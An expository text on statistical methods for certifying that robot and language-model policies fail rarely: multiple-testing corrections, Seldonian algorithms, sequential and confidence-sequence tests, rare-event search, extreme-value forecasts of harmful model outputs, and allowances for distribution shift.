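They tested the correction on 20 plans for turning over an egg in a simulated robot hand. The planner assumed a single density and set of friction values for the egg, but the test runs varied them. Each plan was run 30 times, and the bound was on the 30 percent quantile of its returns at 80 percent confidence. The uncorrected bound is a plan's seventh-lowest return. The correction raises the confidence required for each bound to 98.9 percent, which lowers the bound to the fourth-lowest return. Over 500 repetitions, the corrected bound on the chosen plan reached the required 80 percent confidence, and the uncorrected one did not.

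### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the rest

An evaluator can avoid the Bonferroni correction by choosing a candidate with one set of data and testing it with another. Suppose one of the 20 warehouse candidates has 1 percent bad runs, the other 19 have 5 percent, and the operator has time for 2,340 runs. Under Bonferroni, each candidate gets 117 runs and the safe one passes 31 percent of the time. The operator could instead give each candidate 100 runs, pick the one with the fewest bad runs, and test only that one on the remaining 340, passing it if at most ten are bad. The safe policy is picked about 64 percent of the time and then almost always passes. The chance of accepting an unsafe policy also falls, from 4.6 percent to about 1.6 percent.

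The test set can be used for only one test. An operator who tries the runner-up after the chosen policy fails has to collect fresh runs for it and split the permitted error between the two tests.

Thomas and colleagues apply this idea in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which works from logged data and bounds the average return. The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to search for one candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The search also estimates the lower bound each policy would get in the test and favours policies likely to pass. With a small log, these estimates tend to be too optimistic, so a second version limits how far the candidate can differ from the old policy. When tested with the truncation bound on the mountain car problem, the first version found improvements with 900 logged runs and the second with 400.

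### Seldonian algorithms and insulin doses

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, extended the approach to other kinds of machine learning and to whatever behaviour the user wants to prevent. They call an algorithm "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

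where D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g is positive when that solution behaves unacceptably. The probability is over the data the algorithm might have received. Returning "no solution found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm can always satisfy the condition by declining to answer.

Their reinforcement learning experiment concerned a person with type 1 diabetes who injects insulin before each meal. The dose is

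(blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where CF and CR are two numbers that a physician has to tune for each patient. In the experiment, the physician supplied a range for each number, and the patient used a random pair from those ranges every day. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower pairs of ranges. It could switch to one of them only with 95 percent confidence that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, would not increase.

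With only 27 candidates, the researchers used importance weighting to evaluate them all on the same log instead of splitting the data, and applied a Bonferroni correction. The bounds came from t-tests, which assume that averages follow a bell curve, so the guarantee was approximate.

In 200 trials on a simulated patient, the Seldonian algorithm never made a change that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data, and always did with about five months. A similar algorithm without the safety test always proposed a change, but it needed about 75 days of data before 95 percent of its proposals were safe. The Seldonian algorithm began to find improvements frequently with about the same amount of data, so the safety test caused little delay.

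In another version, the algorithm had to avoid increasing the time spent with high blood sugar. Each of the 27 options either broke this rule or lowered the average return, and the algorithm correctly returned "no solution found" in every trial.

Even with no errors in 200 trials, the true error rate for a given amount of data could still be as high as 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The test also compares each option with the patient's current treatment, so if that treatment often causes low blood sugar, an option that causes it equally often can pass.

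### Tests that reject fewer safe policies

When the data is split, a small training part may lead to a poor choice of candidate, and the test can't use all the data. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) reduces these problems by testing several candidates on the second part. Its policies give a treatment to everyone whose score is above a cutoff, and it tests whether a new cutoff has a better average outcome than the current one.

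1. Using 20 percent of the data, the method finds the cutoff most likely to pass.
2. It adds other cutoffs with higher estimated gains, as long as every cutoff on the list still looks likely to pass after the correction for a longer list.
3. It tests the whole list on the other 80 percent and picks the passing cutoff with the highest estimated gain.

The correction is milder than Bonferroni because neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their estimates tend to err in the same direction. A single test at the 5 percent level requires an estimate 1.64 standard errors above zero. For 20 candidates, Bonferroni raises this threshold to 2.81, but if every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, about 2.2 is enough. The method finds the threshold by simulating normally distributed errors with the correlations seen in the data.

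At a 5 percent error level, the method's pass rate was more than double that of the 2015 t-test method on two synthetic datasets, and 50 percent higher on data from a French job-counselling experiment. A version that tests only one cutoff made similar gains, so much of the improvement came from estimating each policy's effect more precisely. In a further test where no cutoff was better than the current policy, choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain was wrong more than 80 percent of the time, while the new methods stayed within the permitted error.

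*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data both to shortlist candidates and to compute their final bounds. It adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the pass mark, then shortlists the candidates whose noisy bounds clear the noisy mark. Because the noise limits how much any single record can affect the shortlist, the final bounds have to correct only for the shortlisted candidates, with a modest reduction in the permitted error. The size of that reduction depends on the amount of noise, not on the total number of candidates. By the paper's formula, the noise level in its experiments reduces a permitted error of 10 percent to about 8 percent. Less noise would make the shortlist more accurate but require a larger reduction.

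The method was applied to 2,949 policies for deciding which users should get text messages, with about 13,000 observations. A policy had to keep user retention from falling and costs from rising by more than 50 percent. Compared with data splitting and with Bonferroni over all the candidates, the method improved detection rates by up to 300 percent and gains by up to 150 percent. One drawback is that two analysts with the same data can get different policies, because the noise differs.

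Both methods concern averages, but they can be applied to the warehouse limit by counting a good run as 1 and a bad run as 0. The versions that rely on large samples would be risky here because, like the Wald limit, they treat a policy with no bad runs as perfect. An operator with a few hundred runs should use the binomial test and accept the stricter correction.

### Repeated rounds of improvement

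*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also includes a version that runs in rounds. When a new policy passes, the system uses it to collect more data and then looks for a further improvement. The paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 5 percent, the bound for ten rounds is 50 percent instead of 10, and by 20 rounds it reaches 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

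Thomas adds that kδ may be higher than the true probability of error. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 1 − (1−δ)^k, or 40 percent after ten rounds with δ = 0.05. But the rounds share training data, and nobody had shown that the formula still holds in that case.

An operator can limit the total error to δ by giving round j a permitted error of

6δ / (π²j²).

These amounts add up to no more than δ, however many rounds there are. The warehouse robot then needs at least 69 flawless runs in the first round and at least 158 in the tenth.

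The researchers reused old test data in later rounds of their experiments, which introduces bias because earlier results influence which policies are tested next. They judged this bias to be small compared with how conservative their bounds were. The observed error rate was zero in two tasks and below 0.6 percent in mountain car, compared with a permitted 5 percent.

### Checking after every run

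Even a single policy can get many chances to pass. If the evaluator recalculates the binomial test after every run and stops at the first pass, a policy with exactly 5 percent bad runs can pass at run 59 with no bad runs, at run 93 with one, at run 124 with two, and so on. The chance that it has passed is 4.8 percent after 59 runs and 11.7 percent after 181, and keeps rising toward 100 percent as testing continues.

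The same thing can happen with Jiang and Yang's Bayesian rule for landing controllers. Suppose an evaluator initially assumes that all success rates are equally likely and applies the rule after every landing. A controller that lands safely exactly 95 percent of the time then has a 7.8 percent chance of approval within 100 landings, compared with at most 5 percent for a single binomial test.

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that allows a check after every run. It compares two hypotheses, here that the policy has 5 percent bad runs or only 1 percent. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each run by the probability of the result under the second hypothesis, divided by its probability under the first:

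- after a good run, by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042
- after a bad run, by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

The policy passes if the score reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20, which happens, for example, if two of the first seven runs are bad.

The score works like a bettor's money. If 5 percent of runs are bad, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2, which is 1. If more runs are bad, the average is below 1 and the bettor loses money over time. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 euro and makes only fair or unfavorable bets, without going into debt, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. The false acceptance rate is therefore at most 5 percent, however often the evaluator checks the score.

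The table compares the two tests for a policy with exactly 5 percent bad runs.

| Bad runs so far | Binomial test passes at run | Chance of having passed by then | Wald's test passes at run | Chance of having passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 4.8% | 73 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 93 | 7.5% | 113 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 124 | 9.3% | 153 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 153 | 10.6% | 193 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 181 | 11.7% | 233 | 4.6% |

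Wald's test needs more runs for any given number of bad ones, but it can stop early. A policy with 1 percent bad runs passes about 97 percent of the time, after an average of about 115 runs. The fixed test with 181 runs and four bad ones allowed has similar error rates but always takes all 181. Wald's test sometimes takes more than 181 runs, so the operator needs a flexible budget. The evaluator must choose the 1 percent figure in advance. If the policy's true rate differs, the test may take longer or reject more safe policies, but the limit on false acceptance still holds.

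### Confidence sequences

Wald's test checks a policy against one limit on bad runs. An operator who wants a running estimate can use a confidence sequence. This is a series of bounds, one after each run, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them are correct. Ordinary 95 percent bounds each have that chance separately, but the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of bounds computed.

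An evaluator can build the sequence by running a separate bet against every possible share of bad runs. To bet against 5 percent, for instance, the evaluator divides a starting euro evenly among all the lower shares and uses Wald's multipliers for each. When the total reaches 20 euros, the evaluator rules out 5 percent. The upper bound is the highest share not yet ruled out.

After 100 flawless runs, this upper bound is 4.4 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for an evaluator who planned 100 runs and looked once. It first falls below the 5 percent limit after 88 flawless runs, whereas Wald's test requires 73 and the fixed test 59. In return, the evaluator can stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest bound.

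### A running test for language models

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) use such bets to control a language model while it is in service. In their main example, a hospital runs its own model for clinical questions and updates it every week. An automatic checker examines each answer for errors in dosage, contraindications and citations. The hospital's contract allows at most 5 percent of the released answers to fail this check. Because the model keeps changing, a single test before deployment would soon be out of date.

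The system generates five answers to each question and uses their agreement as a measure of confidence. It releases an answer only if the confidence is high enough, and the problem is to decide how high. The researchers set up 15 possible cutoffs and run a separate bet for each one. With a failure limit of α, each answer that a cutoff would release multiplies that cutoff's score by

- 1 + λα if the answer passes the check
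- 1 − λ(1 − α) if it fails.

The stake λ depends only on earlier results. A cutoff is certified when its score is high enough, after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 cutoffs. The system then uses the most permissive certified cutoff, or releases nothing if no cutoff is certified.

Khosravi and Huo prove that with probability at least 1−2δ, the share of failures among released answers stays below α plus a margin at every moment. The margin is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of released answers, so early on the failure share can be well above 5 percent without violating the guarantee. The bound also includes a term that allows for changes in the model. The proof assumes that less confident answers fail more often and that certified cutoffs don't become unsafe too quickly as the model changes.

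Certification can be slow when the limit is strict. With α and δ both at 5 percent, the paper's formula gives a stake of only about 0.055, so each good answer raises the score by less than 0.3 percent. Certifying a cutoff would take about 2,240 answers without a failure. The paper proves that its method has the best possible dependence on the gap between the failure rate and the limit, but this does not rule out bets that certify faster when failures are very rare.

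The tests covered 480 streams of questions from eight benchmarks, 160 streams with deliberately difficult changes in the questions, and 10,300 rounds with models that kept learning. Of the ten methods compared, this was the only one that stayed within its guarantee in every setting without refusing to release answers. All these results rely on the automatic checker to identify failures. If the checker misses a dangerous dose, the running test counts the answer as good and raises the score.

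## Rare and catastrophic failures beyond the quantile

A policy can meet the warehouse limit and still have almost 50,000 bad rounds in a million. The limit doesn't restrict how bad those rounds can be, so any of them could injure a worker. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of these robots and each makes 200 rounds a day. A policy that counts as safe could then produce almost 10,000 bad rounds a day. Even if only one round in a million injured someone, there would be an injury about every five days.

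The operator can set a separate, much lower limit for injuries, such as one round in a million. The binomial test works at that limit too, but it takes far more runs.

### The rule of three

The best result an evaluator can get from n runs is no failures. As in the 59-run rule, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is then the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

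By the rule of three, if an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure probability is approximately 3/n. This gives 5.1 percent for 59 runs, close to the exact 4.95, and 30 percent for ten runs, where the exact figure is 26. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also covers other confidence levels. In the approximate version, −ln δ replaces the 3, where δ is one minus the confidence level. Its value is 2.3 at 90 percent confidence and 4.6 at 99.

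To support a failure rate of one in a million, the evaluator needs about 3 million runs without a failure. A single warehouse robot would take 41 years to complete them. The company's whole fleet could complete them in 15 days, but only by deploying the untested policy.

A policy can be safe enough and still be likely to fail this test. One that injures someone once in 2 million runs, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million runs without an injury. To have a 95 percent chance, its injury rate would have to be at most about one in 58 million. If the evaluator plans to allow one injury, the test needs about 4.7 million runs.

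Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its use in medicine to 1975 and notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. After a trial of 3,000 patients without a case, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million or zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30 and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. The same question applies to the robot, because a record without failures is weak evidence of safety if nobody would have noticed a worker's bruised ankle.

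### How many runs evaluators use

The table gives the lowest failure rate that evaluations of various sizes could support at 95 percent confidence, if none of the runs failed.

| Evaluation | Runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical upper end for tests on real robots | 50 | 1 in 17 |
| Shortest warehouse test | 59 | 1 in 20 |
| Large set of test questions for a language model | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |
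| One acceptance test by GS and colleagues | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| OpenAI's check of GPT-5.4 after release | 700,000 | 1 in 234,000 |
| Needed for one in a million | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The OpenAI figure comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Before a release, they take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count misbehaviour. After the release, they repeat the measurements on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

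Even so, the check of GPT-5.4 could only rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred more often than about 1 in 35,000. This limit is looser than the rule of three would give because the researchers assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they corrected for up to ten new kinds. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90 percent chance of containing no instance of it, but a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

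### Searching for failures

In plain sampling, almost all runs test situations the agent handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) look for difficult situations by training a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, which the tester can choose.

A good agent fails too rarely to provide training data for such a network. The researchers therefore use records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They assume that the weaker versions failed in similar situations, even if the final agent fails much less often in each. To find a failure, they draw many starting conditions at random, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until it fails.

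The tests used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human body, which failed if it fell over. The table gives the median over five agents for each task.

| | Random testing | With the failure predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Body: runs to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

By the rule of three, random testing of the simulated body would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than the agent's whole training took. With the predictor, which took 70 minutes to train, finding a fall took six minutes instead of 77 hours.

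A simpler method reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the agents, because that agent had learned to handle those conditions while still failing in others.

### Correcting for the search

A search can show that an agent sometimes fails, but 33 runs chosen for their difficulty don't show how often it fails in normal use. Uesato and colleagues estimate the failure rate with importance weights, the correction that evaluators also use for logged data. The evaluator still picks difficult conditions more often, but gives each failure less weight to compensate.

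Suppose one warehouse round in 1,000 starts on a wet floor. The robot hits someone in 1 percent of wet rounds and in one dry round in a million, so the overall rate is about 11 in a million. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best sampling plan draws each starting condition in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its failure probability.

| Start | Share of normal rounds | Share of test runs | Weight of a collision |
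|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.011 |
| Dry | 99.9% | 90.9% | 1.1 |

The evaluator now sees a collision about once in 1,100 runs instead of once in 91,000. If ten of 11,000 test runs end in a collision on a wet floor, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.011 / 11,000, or 10 in a million.

In the experiments, estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent reliability, took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the body. These 14-fold and 34-fold savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the evaluator has to sample every important kind of failure to estimate the total.

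The estimate is right on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, provided that the predictor never gives a dangerous condition a probability of zero. But a bad predictor can make the estimate too low most of the time. If dry rounds caused 50 collisions in a million, the true rate would be 60 in a million. An evaluator who followed the same plan would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no dry collision in 11,000 runs, and would then report about 10 in a million. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, and using the result of those tests if they turn up several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. They also acknowledge that the method isn't enough when the final agent's failures are nothing like those of the weaker agents.

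### Approaching a disaster in stages

If failures vary in severity, the evaluator can also work towards the worst ones step by step. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for language models using subset simulation, a method from engineering.

1. Run 200 rounds from random starting conditions and keep the worst tenth.
2. Make small random changes to those conditions until there are 200 rounds again, all at least as bad as the best of the rounds that were kept.
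3. Keep the worst tenth of the new set, and repeat until some of the rounds are disasters.
4. Multiply the shares. If the evaluator has kept a tenth four times and half of the final set are disasters, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.5, or 1 in 20,000.

This takes about 1,000 rounds, whereas random testing would need 20,000 on average to see one disaster. The changes in step 2 must follow rules that preserve the relative probability of different conditions. Otherwise, the evaluator would find disasters but not know how likely they are, which is Eshra and colleagues' objection to ordinary attempts to provoke failures.

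They used the method to test ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers, and also tested the open models for endless repetition. An estimate needed as few as 200 evaluations. But they generated the prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary space, and they warn that the probabilities are for comparing models and don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

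The method needs a score that gets gradually worse on the way to a disaster. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method for their agents because they recorded only whether a run failed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea within a single answer, giving more samples to unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the rare outcome.

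### Forecasting the worst query

An evaluator who sees no failures can try to extrapolate from near misses using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of only three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the chance of exceeding a value falls exponentially as the value rises. A plot of the logarithm of that chance against the value is therefore a straight line, which the evaluator can extend.

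*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. A model may answer a harmful query safely in every trial, yet still have a small probability p of giving the harmful answer. The researchers can often calculate p directly from the model's word probabilities. Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps.

1. Find p for each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
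2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of queries that score above each.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, read off the score from the line, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the tenth worst has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the fitted line passes through both points, it gives the following forecasts.

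| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

With each tenfold increase in rarity, the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third, so the probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²·⁷ and so on. A developer who had seen no harmful answers would learn that the worst of a million queries will probably produce one after a few dozen attempts.

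Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined probability as well.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the log-normal baseline they compared it with fits a bell curve to all the scores.

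The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

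If 72 percent of these forecasts were within one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, a factor of over 1,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that such an error made little practical difference, and the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points. But these forecasts can't replace a confidence bound, because nothing limits how often they are too low.

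The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024 and now several generations old. The study's deployments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones extends the line by six orders of magnitude instead of three.

Later results are mixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk by importance sampling, then makes an extreme value forecast. The forecast worked on held-out queries, but this was a mild test because the held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its more precise estimates for single rare events as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues.

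Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Gumbel-tail method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They looked at the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

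Their analysis helps explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were usually too high and these forecasts were too low. With only ten points, random error tends to make the line too steep, which raises the forecast. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare kind of dangerous input, the forecast is too low.

### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

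Extreme value theory can also help to train a safer policy. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a second result from the theory. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high boundary approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. During training, the algorithm takes all runs with an above-average total penalty, fits this curve to the excesses, and requires

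average penalty + a chosen quantile of the excesses ≤ limit.

If the average penalty is 12, half of all runs exceed it, and a tenth of those exceed it by more than 9, the left side of the constraint is 12 + 9 = 21. About 5 percent of runs have a penalty above 21. The policy passes if the limit is 25. The algorithm also learns more often from runs with extreme rewards or penalties, which would otherwise be too rare to have much influence.

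The researchers tested it on navigation tasks with obstacles and on simulated robots with a speed limit, using a penalty limit of 25 points. In the navigation tasks, the first policies exceeded the penalty limit, but the penalty soon fell below it and stayed there. In the speed-limit tasks, the penalty stayed below 25 points throughout. The algorithm earned task rewards similar to those of a method that limits only the average penalty. That method exceeded the penalty limit in one task, and WCSAC, which limits the tail average, exceeded it in two tasks.

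Gao and colleagues call this "zero constraint violations", but their curves show average penalties, and their proof covers the expected penalty of the updated policy. Individual runs may still have exceeded 25 points. The fit is also far from the extreme tail. The theory requires a high boundary, but they use the average, which excludes only the better-than-average runs. They report that the curve may fit badly when extreme values are close to normal ones. They used about 20 samples per fit, and 20 runs have only an 18 percent chance of including a one-in-100 event.

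To get more samples, the algorithm reuses old runs and multiplies each penalty by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This can keep the average correct, but it may turn a penalty of 20 into one of 40 that never occurred in any run, so it doesn't reproduce the tail. The experiments support using the method to train more cautious policies, but the finished policy still needs a separate test.

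### Disasters with a separate cause

Extrapolation assumes that the unobserved part of the tail follows the same pattern as the observed part. Suppose the warehouse robot scores below 80 in one round in 10, below 70 in one in 100, and below 60 in one in 1,000, because of delays and dropped boxes. Extending this pattern predicts a score below 30 in one round in a million. But about once every 200,000 rounds, a software fault switches off the sensor that detects people, and the robot drives into someone. A test of 1,000 rounds has a 0.5 percent chance of including the fault. The operator can't learn about the fault from the other rounds, because dropping boxes has nothing to do with the sensor. In a million rounds, the operator can expect about five collisions that the extrapolation did not predict.

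Schwarzer and Niekum built a small version of this problem in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15 percent of the grids contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test set of 96 grids has an 87 percent chance of including no grids with traps, but a deployment of 1,920 will contain about three. The forecast from the test set was far too low, and fitting a better curve to the same data could not have fixed it.

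The proposed solution is to retrain the agent to make the forecast accurate. The method repeatedly splits a large set of grids into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusts the agent to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of 14 and the worst loss of return to less than a third of its original size. Ordinary training for higher returns reduced the error just as much, although the new method was twice as accurate after a further statistical correction. The training set has to include grids with traps, so the developer must already know that traps exist.

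The staged search has the same weakness as extrapolation, because rounds with more and more dropped boxes don't bring it any closer to finding a sensor fault. A failure predictor could find the fault if earlier versions of the robot also had it and something in the starting conditions triggers it.

When the evaluator knows about a possible cause of failure, testing it separately takes fewer rounds. Suppose maintenance records show that the sensor fails in at most one round in 100,000. The evaluator switches it off in 300 simulated rounds, and the robot stops safely every time. By the rule of three, at most 1 percent of sensor failures lead to a collision, so this cause leads to a collision in at most one in 10 million rounds. Random testing would have needed 30 million rounds to support the same figure. Williams and colleagues propose a similar method for language models, in which the evaluator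 samples risky conversations more heavily and then corrects for the bias.

The evaluator can repeat this for worn brakes, blocked cameras and every other fault on the list. Collisions caused by unlisted faults will appear only in ordinary rounds. After n ordinary rounds without a collision, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of such a collision per round is still 3/n.

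## When the conditions of use differ from the conditions of the test

The 3/n limit, like every other bound computed from trial runs, assumes that the runs are independent draws from the situations the policy will meet in use. Suppose the operator tests the warehouse robot in June, when the floor is always dry. In winter, 3 percent of rounds cross a wet patch where the robot always drops its load and scores below 60. A policy with 5 percent bad rounds in June will have about 7.9 percent in winter, and the operator could not have found this out by running more rounds in June.

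### What a small shift costs

Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of conditions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV = max over events A of |P_test(A) − P_use(A)|.

A bad run is an event, so

share of bad runs in use ≤ share of bad runs in the test + TV.

With a distance of 0.03, a certified limit of 5 percent therefore rises to 8 percent. The wet floor does slightly less harm than this worst case because a few of the rounds it spoils would have been bad anyway.

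To be sure that the failure rate in use is at most 5 percent, the evaluator has to certify a rate of at most 2 percent in the test. At 95 percent confidence, this takes 149 runs without a failure instead of 59. Safe policies then fail the test more often.

| Shift allowed for | Limit to certify in the test | Flawless runs needed | Chance that a policy with 1% bad test runs passes |
|---|---|---|---|
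| None | 5% | 59 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 74 | 48% |
| 0.02 | 3% | 99 | 37% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 149 | 22% |
| 0.04 | 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

An evaluator who ignores the shift will accept too many unsafe policies. Suppose a policy goes badly in 2 percent of runs in the test and 5 percent in use. Its chance of passing rises from 30 percent with 59 test runs to 70 percent with 181, because the extra runs give a more precise estimate of the 2 percent rate, not the 5 percent rate.

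Total variation distance can also be far too pessimistic, because it counts even harmless differences. If the operator repaints the shelves, every camera image changes and the distance between the old and new images may be 1, although the robot works as well as before. Comparing the returns makes more sense.

### Simulator error

Vincent and colleagues do this for policies tested in a simulator. They measure the error of the simulator by

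s = the largest value, over all x, of (share of real runs that return x or less − share of simulated runs that return x or less).

This number excludes improvements and is never larger than the total variation distance. To allow for an error of s, the evaluator computes the quantile bound at tail level α − s instead of α, which gives the same numbers of runs as the table above. An evaluator who counts bad runs adds s to the Clopper–Pearson limit. For the tail average, the evaluator assumes that an extra share s of all runs has the worst possible return.

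Vincent and colleagues also work out how much confidence remains if the evaluator makes no allowance for the shift. With 1,000 runs, a 5 percent tail and an error of 0.01, the guaranteed confidence of the quantile bound falls from about 96 percent to 59 percent, while that of the tail-average bound falls only from 95 to 81 percent. The quantile bound is more sensitive because it is more precise, so a small shift is enough to push the true quantile below it. They advise against choosing a loose bound as a safety margin and recommend allowing for the shift explicitly.

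That allowance lowers the bound on the tail average more than the bound on the quantile. Policy A from the earlier comparison never scores below 65, so it can pass the quantile test with an allowance of 0.03 after 149 runs. Its tail average is 68, but if the worst possible return is −100, an allowance of 0.01 means that a fifth of the tail counts as −100, and the bound can't rise above 32 however many runs the evaluator makes. With a threshold of 60, even an allowance of 0.003 makes the policy fail the tail-average test.

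Vincent and colleagues checked their formulas by changing how much the starting state varied. For the running robot Half Cheetah, the quantile bound always had at least the predicted confidence. When the starting states varied less, the formula predicted lower confidence, but the actual confidence rose. For the four-legged Ant, they built bounds on the failure rate that allowed for increases of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Each bound kept the chosen confidence as long as the failure rate rose by no more than the allowed amount.

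Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that s may be hard to know. Measuring it can take more real runs than certifying the policy directly. Even if the real returns matched the simulated ones perfectly, the evaluator would need about 1,665 real runs to show with 95 percent confidence, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, that s is at most 0.03, whereas 59 flawless real runs would have been enough to certify the policy. The allowance is more useful when the operator has records of how earlier policies performed in both the simulator and the warehouse.

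Guessing the effect of a change is risky, because changes that look similar can have very different effects. In the paper by Vincent and colleagues that includes the ice-pouring robot, changes to the scene were harmful in two simulated tasks, Can and Square, and benign in the others.

### Conditions that drift

A shift can also be gradual. Suppose the robot's brakes wear, and its share of bad rounds rises by half a percentage point a month, from 1 percent in January to 6.5 percent in December. The average over the year is 3.75 percent, so the robot could well pass a test on the pooled records. But at this rate, 7 percent of rounds will be bad the following January.

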